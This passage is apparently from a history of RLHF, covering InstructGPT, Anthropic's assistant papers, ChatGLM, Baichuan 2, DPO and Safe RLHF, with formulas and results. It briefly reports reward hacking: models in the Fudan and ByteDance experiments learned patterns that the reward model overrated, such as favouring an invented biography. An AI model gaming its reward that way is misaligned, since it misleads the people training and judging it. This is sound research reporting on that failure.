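A log ratio of 20 means that the answer has become nearly 500 million times more probable. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a 100-token answer reaches this ratio if each token becomes about 22% more probable. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over the model's own answers.

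PPO's own limit applies within each round of updates. With OpenAI's setting of 0.2, moving a token's probability more than about 20% from its value at the start of the round does not further improve the training objective. The model could still change a lot over many rounds, and the KL penalty discourages this by always comparing it with the same supervised model. Of the values of β the researchers tried, 0.01 to 0.02 gave the best results, while people rated the answers poorly at both 0 and 2.

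### How people rated the results

People rated GPT-3's plain outputs lowest. Their ratings were higher when GPT-3's prompt included several worked examples, higher still for the model trained only on written answers, and highest for the models trained with PPO. In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

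Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised-only model of the same size is more informative. People preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, so the last two steps added a good deal to what the examples had achieved, at least on requests from OpenAI's customers. But InstructGPT also took more human work, because it was trained on rankings for 33,207 prompts as well. Nobody tested what the contractors would have achieved by spending the same effort on writing more answers.

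InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that invite false answers. When people judged the answers, the improvement was, in the researchers' words, "small but significant". An automatic judge showed a larger one, rating 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, 27% of the supervised model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. By those scores, nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning, but the test's creators told the researchers that the automatic judge exaggerated the gains of the PPO models.

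On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented details 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was about 25% less likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text when told to be respectful, but no less likely without that instruction. It was also no less biased on two standard tests.

InstructGPT was trained on the preferences of 40 people, so it might have pleased only them. To check, the researchers hired a second group who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

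Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Both models did worse than the one trained on OpenAI's much smaller set of written answers, and people preferred InstructGPT to each of them nearly 80% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of OpenAI's customer requests, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The public instruction data available to people outside OpenAI at the time was therefore a poor substitute for its private set.

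### The alignment tax

Training a model to be a better assistant can make it worse at other things. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues measured it on standard benchmarks, and these are some of the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
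|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Reinforcement learning reduced performance most in reading comprehension and translation. Adding a pretraining term to the objective recovered much of the loss, and on HellaSwag InstructGPT then outperformed GPT-3. Increasing the KL penalty instead did not restore the lost performance in tests on the smallest model, even with a coefficient 100 times the usual value, and it considerably reduced the reward.

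Most of the loss on DROP had already occurred in supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF did not cause all of it. The size of the loss also depends on the prompt. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the supervised model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, and InstructGPT scored 33.3.

The researchers cared about the alignment tax because developers might refuse to use a safety method that made their models less capable. They concluded that the tax was low for RLHF. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) and the supervised-only model took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. For a company that already had a base model, the main obstacles were collecting human data and finding the skill to make PPO work.

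### Anthropic's assistants

Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, worked on the same problem in parallel. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and OpenAI's researchers adopted much the same criteria for InstructGPT. The paper was explicitly motivated by safety and opens with the possibility that more powerful and widely used AI systems could have devastating effects. Anthropic's researchers thought a general assistant was a good place to practise alignment because it could fail in so many ways.

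They began with the simplest method they could think of. Two of them wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful assistant, and placed it before each request. This alone made the models behave noticeably better, and large models lost almost none of their ability on other tasks. The researchers could then train a model to respond as though the prompt were there, a procedure they called context distillation. A developer could thus get something like a chat assistant from a good base model without any human comparisons.

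But Askell and colleagues doubted that prompts would be enough, since imitating an honest person doesn't make a model honest about its own abilities. They compared imitation with preference modelling, Anthropic's name for training what OpenAI called a reward model. Preference modelling did much better when outputs varied in quality by degree, as summaries do, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. It had little or no advantage when outputs were simply right or wrong, such as programs that either pass or fail their tests.

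Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers used judgements that people had already made for free. They drew on votes on Reddit and on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and on Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reversed as vandalism. In preference model pretraining, a language model first learns to predict these public judgements, then trains on the smaller set of comparisons collected for the task. The extra stage helped most when comparisons were scarce, and large models improved clearly in tests with as few as 500 pairs.

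The following year, Anthropic trained assistants with the full method. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the two separate sets of comparisons the company collected. For one, people asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the other, they tried to provoke it into saying something harmful, a practice called red teaming, and judged the responses for harmlessness. OpenAI, by contrast, had told its contractors to put the user's wishes first during training. With separate sets, Anthropic could train one model on helpfulness alone and another on both sets, and the model trained on both was significantly more harmless.

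Bai and colleagues returned to continuing feedback, collecting new comparisons and training new models about once a week. They found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward requires about four times as much divergence. They also reported that training improved performance on almost all the language benchmarks they tried, a better result than OpenAI's. The two companies used different models and tests, so their results do not contradict each other, but together they suggest that RLHF does not always carry an alignment tax.

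Anthropic next tried to replace human judgements of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, its researchers started with a model that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to be harmless, and gave it a short list of written principles. In the first stage, the model criticised its own harmful answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers. Those choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained the preference model for reinforcement learning. A developer could now change what the assistant refuses by editing the principles instead of hiring people to judge thousands of new pairs.

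Constitutional AI is only partly RLHF, because humans don't label which responses are harmful. It came out within weeks of ChatGPT, so Chinese developers who took up post-training in 2023 could read about both RLHF and a partial replacement for it.

### What an outsider could get by early 2023

By then a developer outside OpenAI and Anthropic could read in considerable detail how the method worked. The two companies had released much less of what they had built with it.

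| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The loss functions, objectives and order of training | OpenAI's full account of how it trained ChatGPT |
| Settings | Learning rates, batch sizes and KL coefficients from Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues | The settings for ChatGPT |
| Code | Ziegler's training code for a small GPT-2; Stiennon's code for running 1.3-billion-parameter models | The training code for InstructGPT and ChatGPT |
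| Models | Ziegler's fine-tuned models with 124 million parameters | The weights of GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT |
| Human data | Some of Ziegler's labels; Stiennon's 64,832 comparisons; Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons | InstructGPT's written answers, rankings and customer prompts |
| Instructions to contractors | OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidelines | The guidelines for ChatGPT |

The published settings were useful because reinforcement learning on language models is easy to get wrong. Ouyang and colleagues reported which reward models were unstable, how quickly they overfitted and which values of the KL coefficient failed, so readers could skip those experiments. The computing power required was also within a company's reach. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, or ten days on 32 GPUs, the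 specialised chips that AI developers use.

The public data was less useful for building a Chinese assistant. Stiennon's comparisons were between English summaries of Reddit posts, about two-thirds of which came from relationship forums. Anthropic's comparisons, published in 2022, came from conversations with an assistant, so they were much closer to what a chatbot developer needed. Researchers still use them. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) used 80 of the pairs to study a small model from Meta. But Anthropic's comparisons were also in English, and they recorded what workers hired by an American company considered helpful or harmful.

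OpenAI published no technical paper on ChatGPT. In its announcement, the company said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT but had collected the data somewhat differently, with people writing both sides of a conversation. The announcement did not include the amount of data or the size of the model. But ChatGPT's answers were available to anyone who could get an account, and a developer could use them for distillation.

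## ChatGLM: supervised examples first, human feedback later

Zhipu and Tsinghua University already had a large base model, GLM-130B, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 130 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and its developers had released it openly that August. They built their first chat assistant on GLM-130B and trained it mostly on written examples. They did not publish a full account of how they used human comparisons until 2024.

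### A base model before ChatGPT

The developers set out in late 2021 to match or surpass GPT-3, according to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), their own history of the project. They pretrained their model slightly differently from GPT-3, by blanking out passages of text and having the model fill them in token by token, using the surrounding text. In some examples the blank covered the last half of the text or more, which made the task close to ordinary next-token prediction.

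Most of the eight-month project went into preparation, according to Dong's 2023 slides, *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试* (roughly, "Some attempts on the way from GLM-130B to ChatGLM"). The team adapted its software to several kinds of chip and worked out how to keep training stable. The final run lasted from 6 May to 3 July 2022 and used 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. In November 2022, GLM-130B scored about level with GPT-3 on several measures in HELM, a Stanford University comparison of leading models.

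By then, OpenAI had post-trained its models and also improved the base models, for instance by training them on computer code. Dong listed both steps and repeated on several slides that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed a generation gap in "our" research on large models, so Zhipu lacked more than post-training.

Zeng and colleagues say they started tuning GLM-130B to follow instructions after its release, and that ChatGPT then "further motivated" them to apply SFT and RLHF. The word "further" suggests that they would have made some kind of assistant anyway. But the motivation they named was ChatGPT, and they did not mention worries about misaligned AI.

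The Tsinghua researchers took the plan from OpenAI's research. Dong described OpenAI's progress in three steps and compared each to a stage of growing up: a base model of about 100 billion parameters (reading books), supervised fine-tuning on instructions (getting an education), and reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF (fitting into society). His slides link to OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Another set of Tsinghua slides credits RLHF with greatly improving ChatGPT's answers. The researchers therefore knew about RLHF and thought it important before they had much experience using it.

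### What the developers launched in March 2023

On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Zhipu opened a test of ChatGLM-130B on its website. In a presentation for Zhipu, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, Zhang (2023) called it the first available chat model in China. The developers also released ChatGLM-6B, a much smaller model with 6.2 billion parameters. In compressed form, it ran on an ordinary graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. By late May people had downloaded it two million times.

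The developers' descriptions of how they trained these models differ slightly. In his slides of May 2023, Dong labelled both "SFT + RLHF". The model card for ChatGLM-6B also listed "reinforcement learning with human feedback", along with supervised fine-tuning and an unexplained "feedback bootstrap". The Tsinghua group, which publishes its models under the name THUDM, wrote there that ChatGLM-6B used "technology similar to ChatGPT". This wording comes from a version of the card that the group revised after releasing the next model, ChatGLM2-6B, in June 2023.

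A year later, Zeng and colleagues described a much smaller role for RLHF. They wrote that they had supplemented ChatGLM-6B's pretraining "mostly by SFT" (supervised fine-tuning). Before the launch, they had created prompts and answers from scratch and fine-tuned the model on them, "while also starting to examine how to effectively apply RLHF".

Both descriptions could be true if the developers did a little RLHF before the launch. But none of these accounts gives the number of human comparisons used for the March 2023 models, describes their reward model or measures what reinforcement learning added. The later account is more believable, because resembling ChatGPT was a selling point in the spring of 2023. On this evidence, the first ChatGLM models were essentially supervised models.

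According to Zeng and colleagues, the model's developers wrote most of the first prompts and answers themselves, work that OpenAI had given to contractors. For later models, Zhipu combined in-house annotation with data bought from other companies. The developers also reported that real human prompts and interactions, as opposed to answers from templates or other models, were vital to the quality of supervised fine-tuning. This counts against the idea that ChatGLM began as a copy of ChatGPT's answers, but it is the developers' own account, and they published no experiment to support it.

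Human feedback also can't explain most of the changes in the next two generations, each of which the developers pretrained from scratch. ChatGLM-6B solved 1.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The base model of ChatGLM3-6B, released in October 2023, solved 72.3% before any post-training.

### Why a published method was hard to use

Developers who had read OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers could still spend months failing to make RLHF work. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), from Fudan University in Shanghai and TikTok's owner ByteDance, described such failures in unusual detail in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They called stable RLHF training an unsolved puzzle.

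They started with a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, a version of Meta's LLaMA with further pretraining on Chinese text, and fine-tuned it on a million instruction samples. To train reward models, they used 160,000 of the English human comparison pairs that Anthropic had published, but they had to hire professional annotators to label 39,000 pairs in Chinese.

When Zheng and colleagues ran plain PPO, the usual measurements looked healthy, with the training loss settling and the reward rising. But when people or GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the supervised model, they did not find the improvement that the reward implied. The model had learned a few patterns that the reward model overrated and used them everywhere, which Zheng and colleagues called pattern collapse. The 2017 researchers had seen the same problem in Pong, and OpenAI had seen it in its summaries.

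The reward models made mistakes that a language model could exploit. In one example, the question was who Zou Kai was. One answer correctly described an Olympic gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988, and a longer one gave an invented date of birth, birthplace and career. The Chinese reward model scored the invented answer significantly higher. The English reward model scored a confident but inaccurate description of an Iraqi dish above an answer that said more information was needed.

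A reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well PPO would work. After 200 training steps, the reward models predicted human choices about as well as they did after a full pass through the data, but PPO worked badly when the researchers started from the 200-step version.

The researchers then changed PPO one piece at a time and found better warning signs of collapse. A collapsing model gave longer answers, drifted further from the supervised model and produced text with lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to the model. Limiting the size of the rewards delayed the collapse. Only two changes, a KL penalty on every token and a bonus for varied token choices, kept training stable for a long time. The bonus was very sensitive to its settings, so they recommended the penalty.

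This finding differed from published advice. Anthropic had used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 and seen little effect, while Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 in the corresponding test and found the penalty critical. Both results can be right because Anthropic's models and data were different, but a laboratory that copied Anthropic's setting might have seen its model collapse.

They named their final version PPO-max. It combines these changes:

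- It rescales each reward using the average and spread of past rewards, then cuts off extreme values.
- It applies the KL penalty to every token.
- It starts the value model, which predicts how much reward to expect, as a copy of the reward model and trains it for a while before the language model begins to change.
- It updates the language model only on recent answers and limits the size of each update.
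- It keeps some ordinary pretraining in the objective, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

With these changes, the training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. The researchers had aimed mainly for stability, but the answers improved too. On harmful English requests, people preferred the RLHF model's answer 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. On requests for help, the gap was smaller, 44% to 30%. When GPT-4 compared the Chinese models with ChatGPT on harmful requests, the supervised model lost 37% of the comparisons and the RLHF model lost 29%.

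They also tried applying PPO directly to the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. The model's language ability deteriorated severely, and it did not become a usable assistant. Supervised fine-tuning could produce one without RLHF.

Eight months after ChatGPT came out, Zheng and colleagues released the PPO-max code and both reward models. This gave Chinese developers a tested implementation and reward models they could use instead of collecting some of their own comparisons. At least in this case, some of the concern about safety reached China along with the method. The researchers gave safety as a reason for the work, citing OpenAI's view that progress in safety should speed up relative to progress in capability. They expected RLHF to control harmful outputs better than supervised examples alone.

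### Zhipu's comparisons and reward model

By early 2024 Zhipu was using RLHF on a large scale. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) described the process behind the company's online assistant and tested it on models with 6 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The ChatGLM team took prompts from real uses of the assistant and sorted them by what the user wanted, so that every kind of request had enough examples. A program then removed prompts whose purpose or meaning was unclear and prompts that no model could answer, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number.

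Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and chose the better answer overall, considering helpfulness and safety. An answer that mixed English into Chinese counted as less helpful. Safety covered harmful and toxic content and anything that might provoke controversy. The researchers discarded ties and circular preferences, where an annotator preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

This left 221,866 comparisons. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many outputs the contractors ranked for each prompt. Zhipu's collection was of a similar order of magnitude and was in Chinese, the language its customers used. No foreign laboratory had published anything comparable in Chinese that Zhipu could use instead.

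The reward model started as a copy of the supervised ChatGLM and learned from these pairs with the same loss as InstructGPT's. That loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so the scores themselves can drift during training. To pull the scores towards zero, the researchers added the sum of their squares to the loss.

Like the people who judged OpenAI's summaries, Zhipu's annotators tended to choose longer answers. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the reward model from learning this shortcut by balancing the data:

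1. They computed the difference in length between the two answers in each pair.
2. They sorted the pairs into buckets with similar differences.
3. Within each bucket they made the number of pairs in which people chose the longer answer equal to the number in which people chose the shorter one.

Suppose one bucket holds pairs in which the answers differ by about 100 tokens, and people chose the longer answer in 700 of them and the shorter in 300. A model could predict 70% of the choices from length alone. After the researchers balance the bucket, length no longer predicts which answer people chose, so the reward model has to learn from other differences between the answers.

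The 32-billion-parameter reward model agreed with carefully checked human choices 65% of the time, and the 6-billion-parameter one 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The larger model's result is similar to the roughly 64% that Meta reported for its largest Llama 2 reward model on different data. A reward model this inaccurate can still improve a chat model because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many thousands of answers. A consistent preference for length would instead push every answer to be longer, which is a good reason to correct that bias even if accuracy hardly rises.

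### PPO with a reference answer

Before reinforcement learning began, ChatGLM wrote several answers to each prompt. If the reward model gave all of them about the same score, the researchers dropped the prompt, because ChatGLM could learn little from it.

The scores also varied a great deal between kinds of request. One poem might score higher than one solution to a mathematics problem simply because the reward model gave poems higher scores. Hou and colleagues therefore had the model write one reference answer to every prompt in advance, and subtracted its score:

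R(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here y_ref is the reference answer, and the last term is the same KL penalty as in InstructGPT. If a new poem scores 2.0 and the reference poem 2.3, the difference is −0.3, so training treats the new poem as worse than the reference. A mathematics answer that scores 0.5 when its reference scored 0.1 gets +0.4, even though its raw score is much lower than the new poem's.

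Subtracting the reference doesn't change which answer to a prompt is best, since every answer's score drops by the same amount, but it gives the algorithm a less noisy signal. PPO's value model should learn to make a similar correction, but it starts with poor estimates. DeepSeek's GRPO relies on a similar comparison.

The reward rose similarly in test runs with and without the reference. The run with the reference started near zero and was more stable. The researchers write that the run without it drifted less from the supervised model, which counts slightly against their method. They did not ask people which run produced better answers.

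Reinforcement learning also damaged skills that the reward model didn't measure. After supervised fine-tuning the model introduced itself as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also produced invalid JSON, a format for passing data between programs in which one misplaced bracket can make the output unusable. Annotators' comparisons of conversational answers would rarely train a reward model to detect such errors.

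To prevent this, Hou and colleagues continued some supervised fine-tuning during PPO, training the model at each step on a small number of human-written answers for particular tasks. OpenAI had mixed in pretraining text for a similar reason, but Zhipu used examples of the behaviours it needed in its product.

Running PPO on the 32-billion-parameter model took 8 to 16 servers for two to three days. Each server had eight Nvidia A100 chips, so the run used between about 130 and 380 GPU-days. Generating the answers took more than 80% of the time. Developers often train very large models by putting different layers on different chips. This works well for text that already exists, because the chips can work on different pieces of it at the same time. But a model writing an answer must finish each token before it starts the next, so most of the chips stand idle. For PPO, the researchers instead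 divided the calculations within each layer among the chips.

A company that can pretrain its own models can spare a few hundred GPU-days. The engineering was a greater obstacle, since most public code for RLHF worked only on small models or trained only a small part of a large one.

### How DPO avoids the reward model

Hou and colleagues also tried DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had published in 2023. DPO starts from the same goal as PPO with a KL penalty: for each request x, find a model π that makes the average of

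r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

as large as possible, where the answers y come from π. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, multiplies the supervised model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the total of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the goal is β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π and π* are the same and positive otherwise, so π* gives the maximum.

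Nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many possible answers. But the solution can also express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss for the pair is

−ln σ(β ln(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β ln(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)))

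where σ again turns a difference into a probability. This is the reward model's loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. A developer can reduce it by ordinary training on existing pairs.

At the start π and π₀ are the same model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training moves the logarithm for the preferred answer to 5 and for the rejected one to −5. The difference is 10, and multiplying it by β gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31.

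The derivation shows that the two methods have the same ideal result, but not that they reach it in practice. PPO uses scores for new answers that the model writes as it changes, while DPO uses only a fixed set of pairs, which may no longer resemble what the model would write.

Zhipu used a reward model with DPO, although the method was designed to avoid one. The researchers used it to score the answers, then built training pairs from answers with different scores. This let them make as many pairs as they wanted without sending each one to an annotator. Training was as simple as supervised fine-tuning because all the answers existed beforehand.

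### What people and GPT-4 preferred

The main test of PPO used 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight areas. Two people compared the supervised 32-billion-parameter model's answers with those it gave after PPO. Hou and colleagues told them to call ties readily, so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

| Kind of request | PPO model wins | Tie | Supervised model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% |
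| Role-play | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Extracting meaning | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Multilingual | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% |
| All | 30% | 55% | 15% |

The PPO model won 30% of the comparisons and the supervised model won 15%, a difference the researchers summarise as 15% more wins. Most comparisons had no winner. RLHF therefore improved clearly but moderately on the supervised model, mostly in writing and role-play.

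In mathematics the difference was two percentage points on 50 questions, which could easily be chance. Hou and colleagues suggest that people's preferences depend more on style and formatting than on careful reasoning, so a reward model learns little from them about whether a proof is right. The gain in programming fits this explanation, because most of those requests were for practical guidance, such as how to install a program on Linux.

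To compare PPO with DPO, the researchers had GPT-4 grade answers to the 683 questions of AlignBench, a Chinese test of chat assistants, on a scale from 1 to 10. The supervised 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.37, the DPO version 6.68 and the PPO version 6.75. The scores for the 6-billion-parameter model, in the same order, were 4.58, 4.80 and 4.90.

PPO did slightly better at both sizes, but nobody compared the two sets of answers by hand, and a lead of 0.07 is too small to show much about which method is better. At the larger size, DPO scored higher in mathematics and PPO scored higher in logic. A company could reasonably choose DPO for its simpler training despite the slightly lower overall score.

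GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, and despite the balanced data, the 32-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 306 tokens to 380 with PPO and 411 with DPO. Length may therefore explain some of the gain, but it can't easily explain all of it, because PPO raised the smaller model's score while shortening its answers from 255 tokens to 237. That drop contradicts the researchers' statement that every model's answers became longer.

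### GLM-4 and the search for cheaper feedback

Zhipu trained GLM-4, released in January 2024, with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and further safety training. Annotators now judged answers on qualities including factual accuracy, relevance and safety. Zeng and colleagues still gave supervised fine-tuning the larger role. They wrote that it "largely aligns" the base model with human preferences, and that RLHF helps with remaining problems such as refused requests, unsafe answers, mixtures of Chinese and English, and loss of coherence over long conversations.

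Training on examples of good answers does little to prevent faults such as stray English words in Chinese text, because the model never sees those words marked as mistakes. Training on comparisons between better and worse answers can provide that signal.

By then the developers were also looking for ways to use fewer human comparisons. For mathematics they developed ChatGLM-Math, in which the model criticises its own answers and these critiques are used to select answers for training, without annotators. In another method, Self-Contrast, the model generates many bad answers to serve as the rejected side of each pair. Zeng and colleagues describe Self-Contrast as "feedback-free" but also refer to its use in "RLHF alignment", which is a broader use of "RLHF" than the strict one because nobody compares the answers.

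## Baichuan 2 and the alignment researchers at Peking University

Baichuan described a complete RLHF procedure in September 2023, before Zhipu published its own. The company's report had 55 authors. Seven worked at Peking University, and six of those belonged to a group studying how to make RLHF safer. Safety research could therefore have reached Baichuan's chat models through these researchers as well as through papers.

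### How Baichuan trained its chat models

*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes two base models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, that Baichuan pretrained from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens. The company then turned each into a chat model with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, the order OpenAI had used.

The company collected more than 100,000 supervised examples. Annotators labelled prompts as helpful or harmless according to "key principles similar to Claude", Anthropic's assistant, and a senior annotator checked a sample from each batch and rejected batches that fell short. The researchers did not list the principles. They cited a conversation with Claude as the source, although they cited Anthropic's papers on RLHF and Constitutional AI elsewhere. They therefore seem to have based their standard for this step on Claude and not directly on Anthropic's research.

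To cover every kind of request in the reward model's training data, the Baichuan 2 team sorted prompts into 6 broad categories, 30 subcategories and more than 200 narrower ones. Baichuan 2 models of both sizes and at different stages of training generated the answers. The team trained the reward model with the same loss as InstructGPT's. When annotators were unsure which of two answers was better, the reward model matched their choice 54.5% of the time, hardly more than chance. Its accuracy rose to 70.2% when one answer was slightly better and to 81.5% when one was significantly better. Most of its mistakes were therefore probably on pairs where a mistake mattered little.

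Yang and colleagues also tried training the reward model on responses from open-source datasets and other companies' proprietary models, but this did not improve its accuracy. They gave no figures, but the result is plausible because a reward model only has to rank the answers that its own language model writes. If the result holds more widely, a company that copied ChatGPT's answers for supervised fine-tuning would still need comparisons of its own for RLHF.

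Baichuan ran PPO with the usual four models: the language model, a frozen copy of it for the KL penalty, a reward model and a value model. The value model trained alone for 20 steps before the language model began training, and the whole run lasted 350 iterations. The KL coefficient fell from 0.2 to 0.005 during training. OpenAI had kept the coefficient at 0.02 for InstructGPT, though the two settings are comparable only if the reward models used similar scales.

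All this is good evidence that Baichuan used RLHF in the strict sense. It shows little about what RLHF added, because the researchers did not publish the number of comparisons or a test of the chat models with and without PPO. Their standard benchmark results are for the base models.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

The Peking University group asked annotators to rank the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why with the example of a user asking how to make methamphetamine. A detailed and accurate recipe is more helpful than a refusal but far more dangerous. Annotators who have to choose one overall winner must weigh the two qualities against each other, and they will do so differently. Anthropic had also collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, but from different conversations.

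The group started with hostile questions, many of them from a red-teaming dataset published by Anthropic. Alpaca-7B, a small English-language model from Stanford University, generated the answers. A team of more than 70 annotators checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to "Controversial Topics, Politics", and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The larger version of the resulting dataset covers 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, with 361,903 comparisons on each criterion.

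Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned the two rankings into two models. A reward model R learned helpfulness in the usual way. A cost model C learned harm, with this loss for each pair of answers:

−ln σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − ln σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − ln σ(s₂C(x, y₂))

Here y₁ is the more harmful answer, and s is 1 for an answer that annotators marked harmful and −1 for one they marked harmless. The first term is the ordinary comparison loss. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

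Suppose y₁ is harmful and has a cost of 1.5, while y₂ is harmless and has a cost of −0.5. The loss is 0.13 + 0.20 + 0.47 = 0.80. If both costs were 2 points higher, the first term would stay the same, but the total would rise to 1.86 because the harmless answer would now be on the wrong side of zero. The cost model thus has a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks, and the researchers could use it to set a limit:

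maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

A larger d means the average cost must be lower. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require a cost of zero or less for every answer, but that is hard to ensure with reinforcement learning.

They handled the limit with a non-negative Lagrange multiplier, λ. In effect, PPO trains the language model on R − λC. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is below, so that helpfulness counts for more. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. When λ is 0.5, the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal 1.5. When λ reaches 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal 2, so training now favours the refusal.

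### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B three times, collecting new comparisons each time and new attacks from the second round on. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale would mean that people chose the final model's answer over Alpaca's about 89% of the time.

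Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made annotators agree more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. In Ji and colleagues' tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, the Safe RLHF model's answers beat Alpaca's 86% of the time on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness. A model trained with PPO on overall preferences beat Alpaca 65% and 69% of the time. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values in place of the changing λ, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

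The fall in harmful answers is impressive, but Alpaca was an easy model to improve, since it would readily explain how to steal from a grocery store. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same rounds of attack as the training prompts, and the experiments covered single questions, not conversations. The objective limits only the average harmfulness of answers, so some harmful answers can get through if the others are safe enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

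Later researchers have worked on this weakness. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two versions that need no reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a way to keep the model within its limits during training as well as at the end.

Ji and colleagues also found a cheaper way to get harmless answers from a model. On 140 hostile prompts, Vicuna-7B was about as safe as gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned a Llama model on conversations with ChatGPT, so Vicuna probably learned some of its caution from ChatGPT's answers.

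The Peking researchers were doing safety research, but their main worry differed from Christiano's. Dai and colleagues wrote mostly about discrimination, misinformation and other harmful content in chatbots' answers, and mentioned extreme risks from misaligned AI only in their review of earlier work.

### What the shared authors establish

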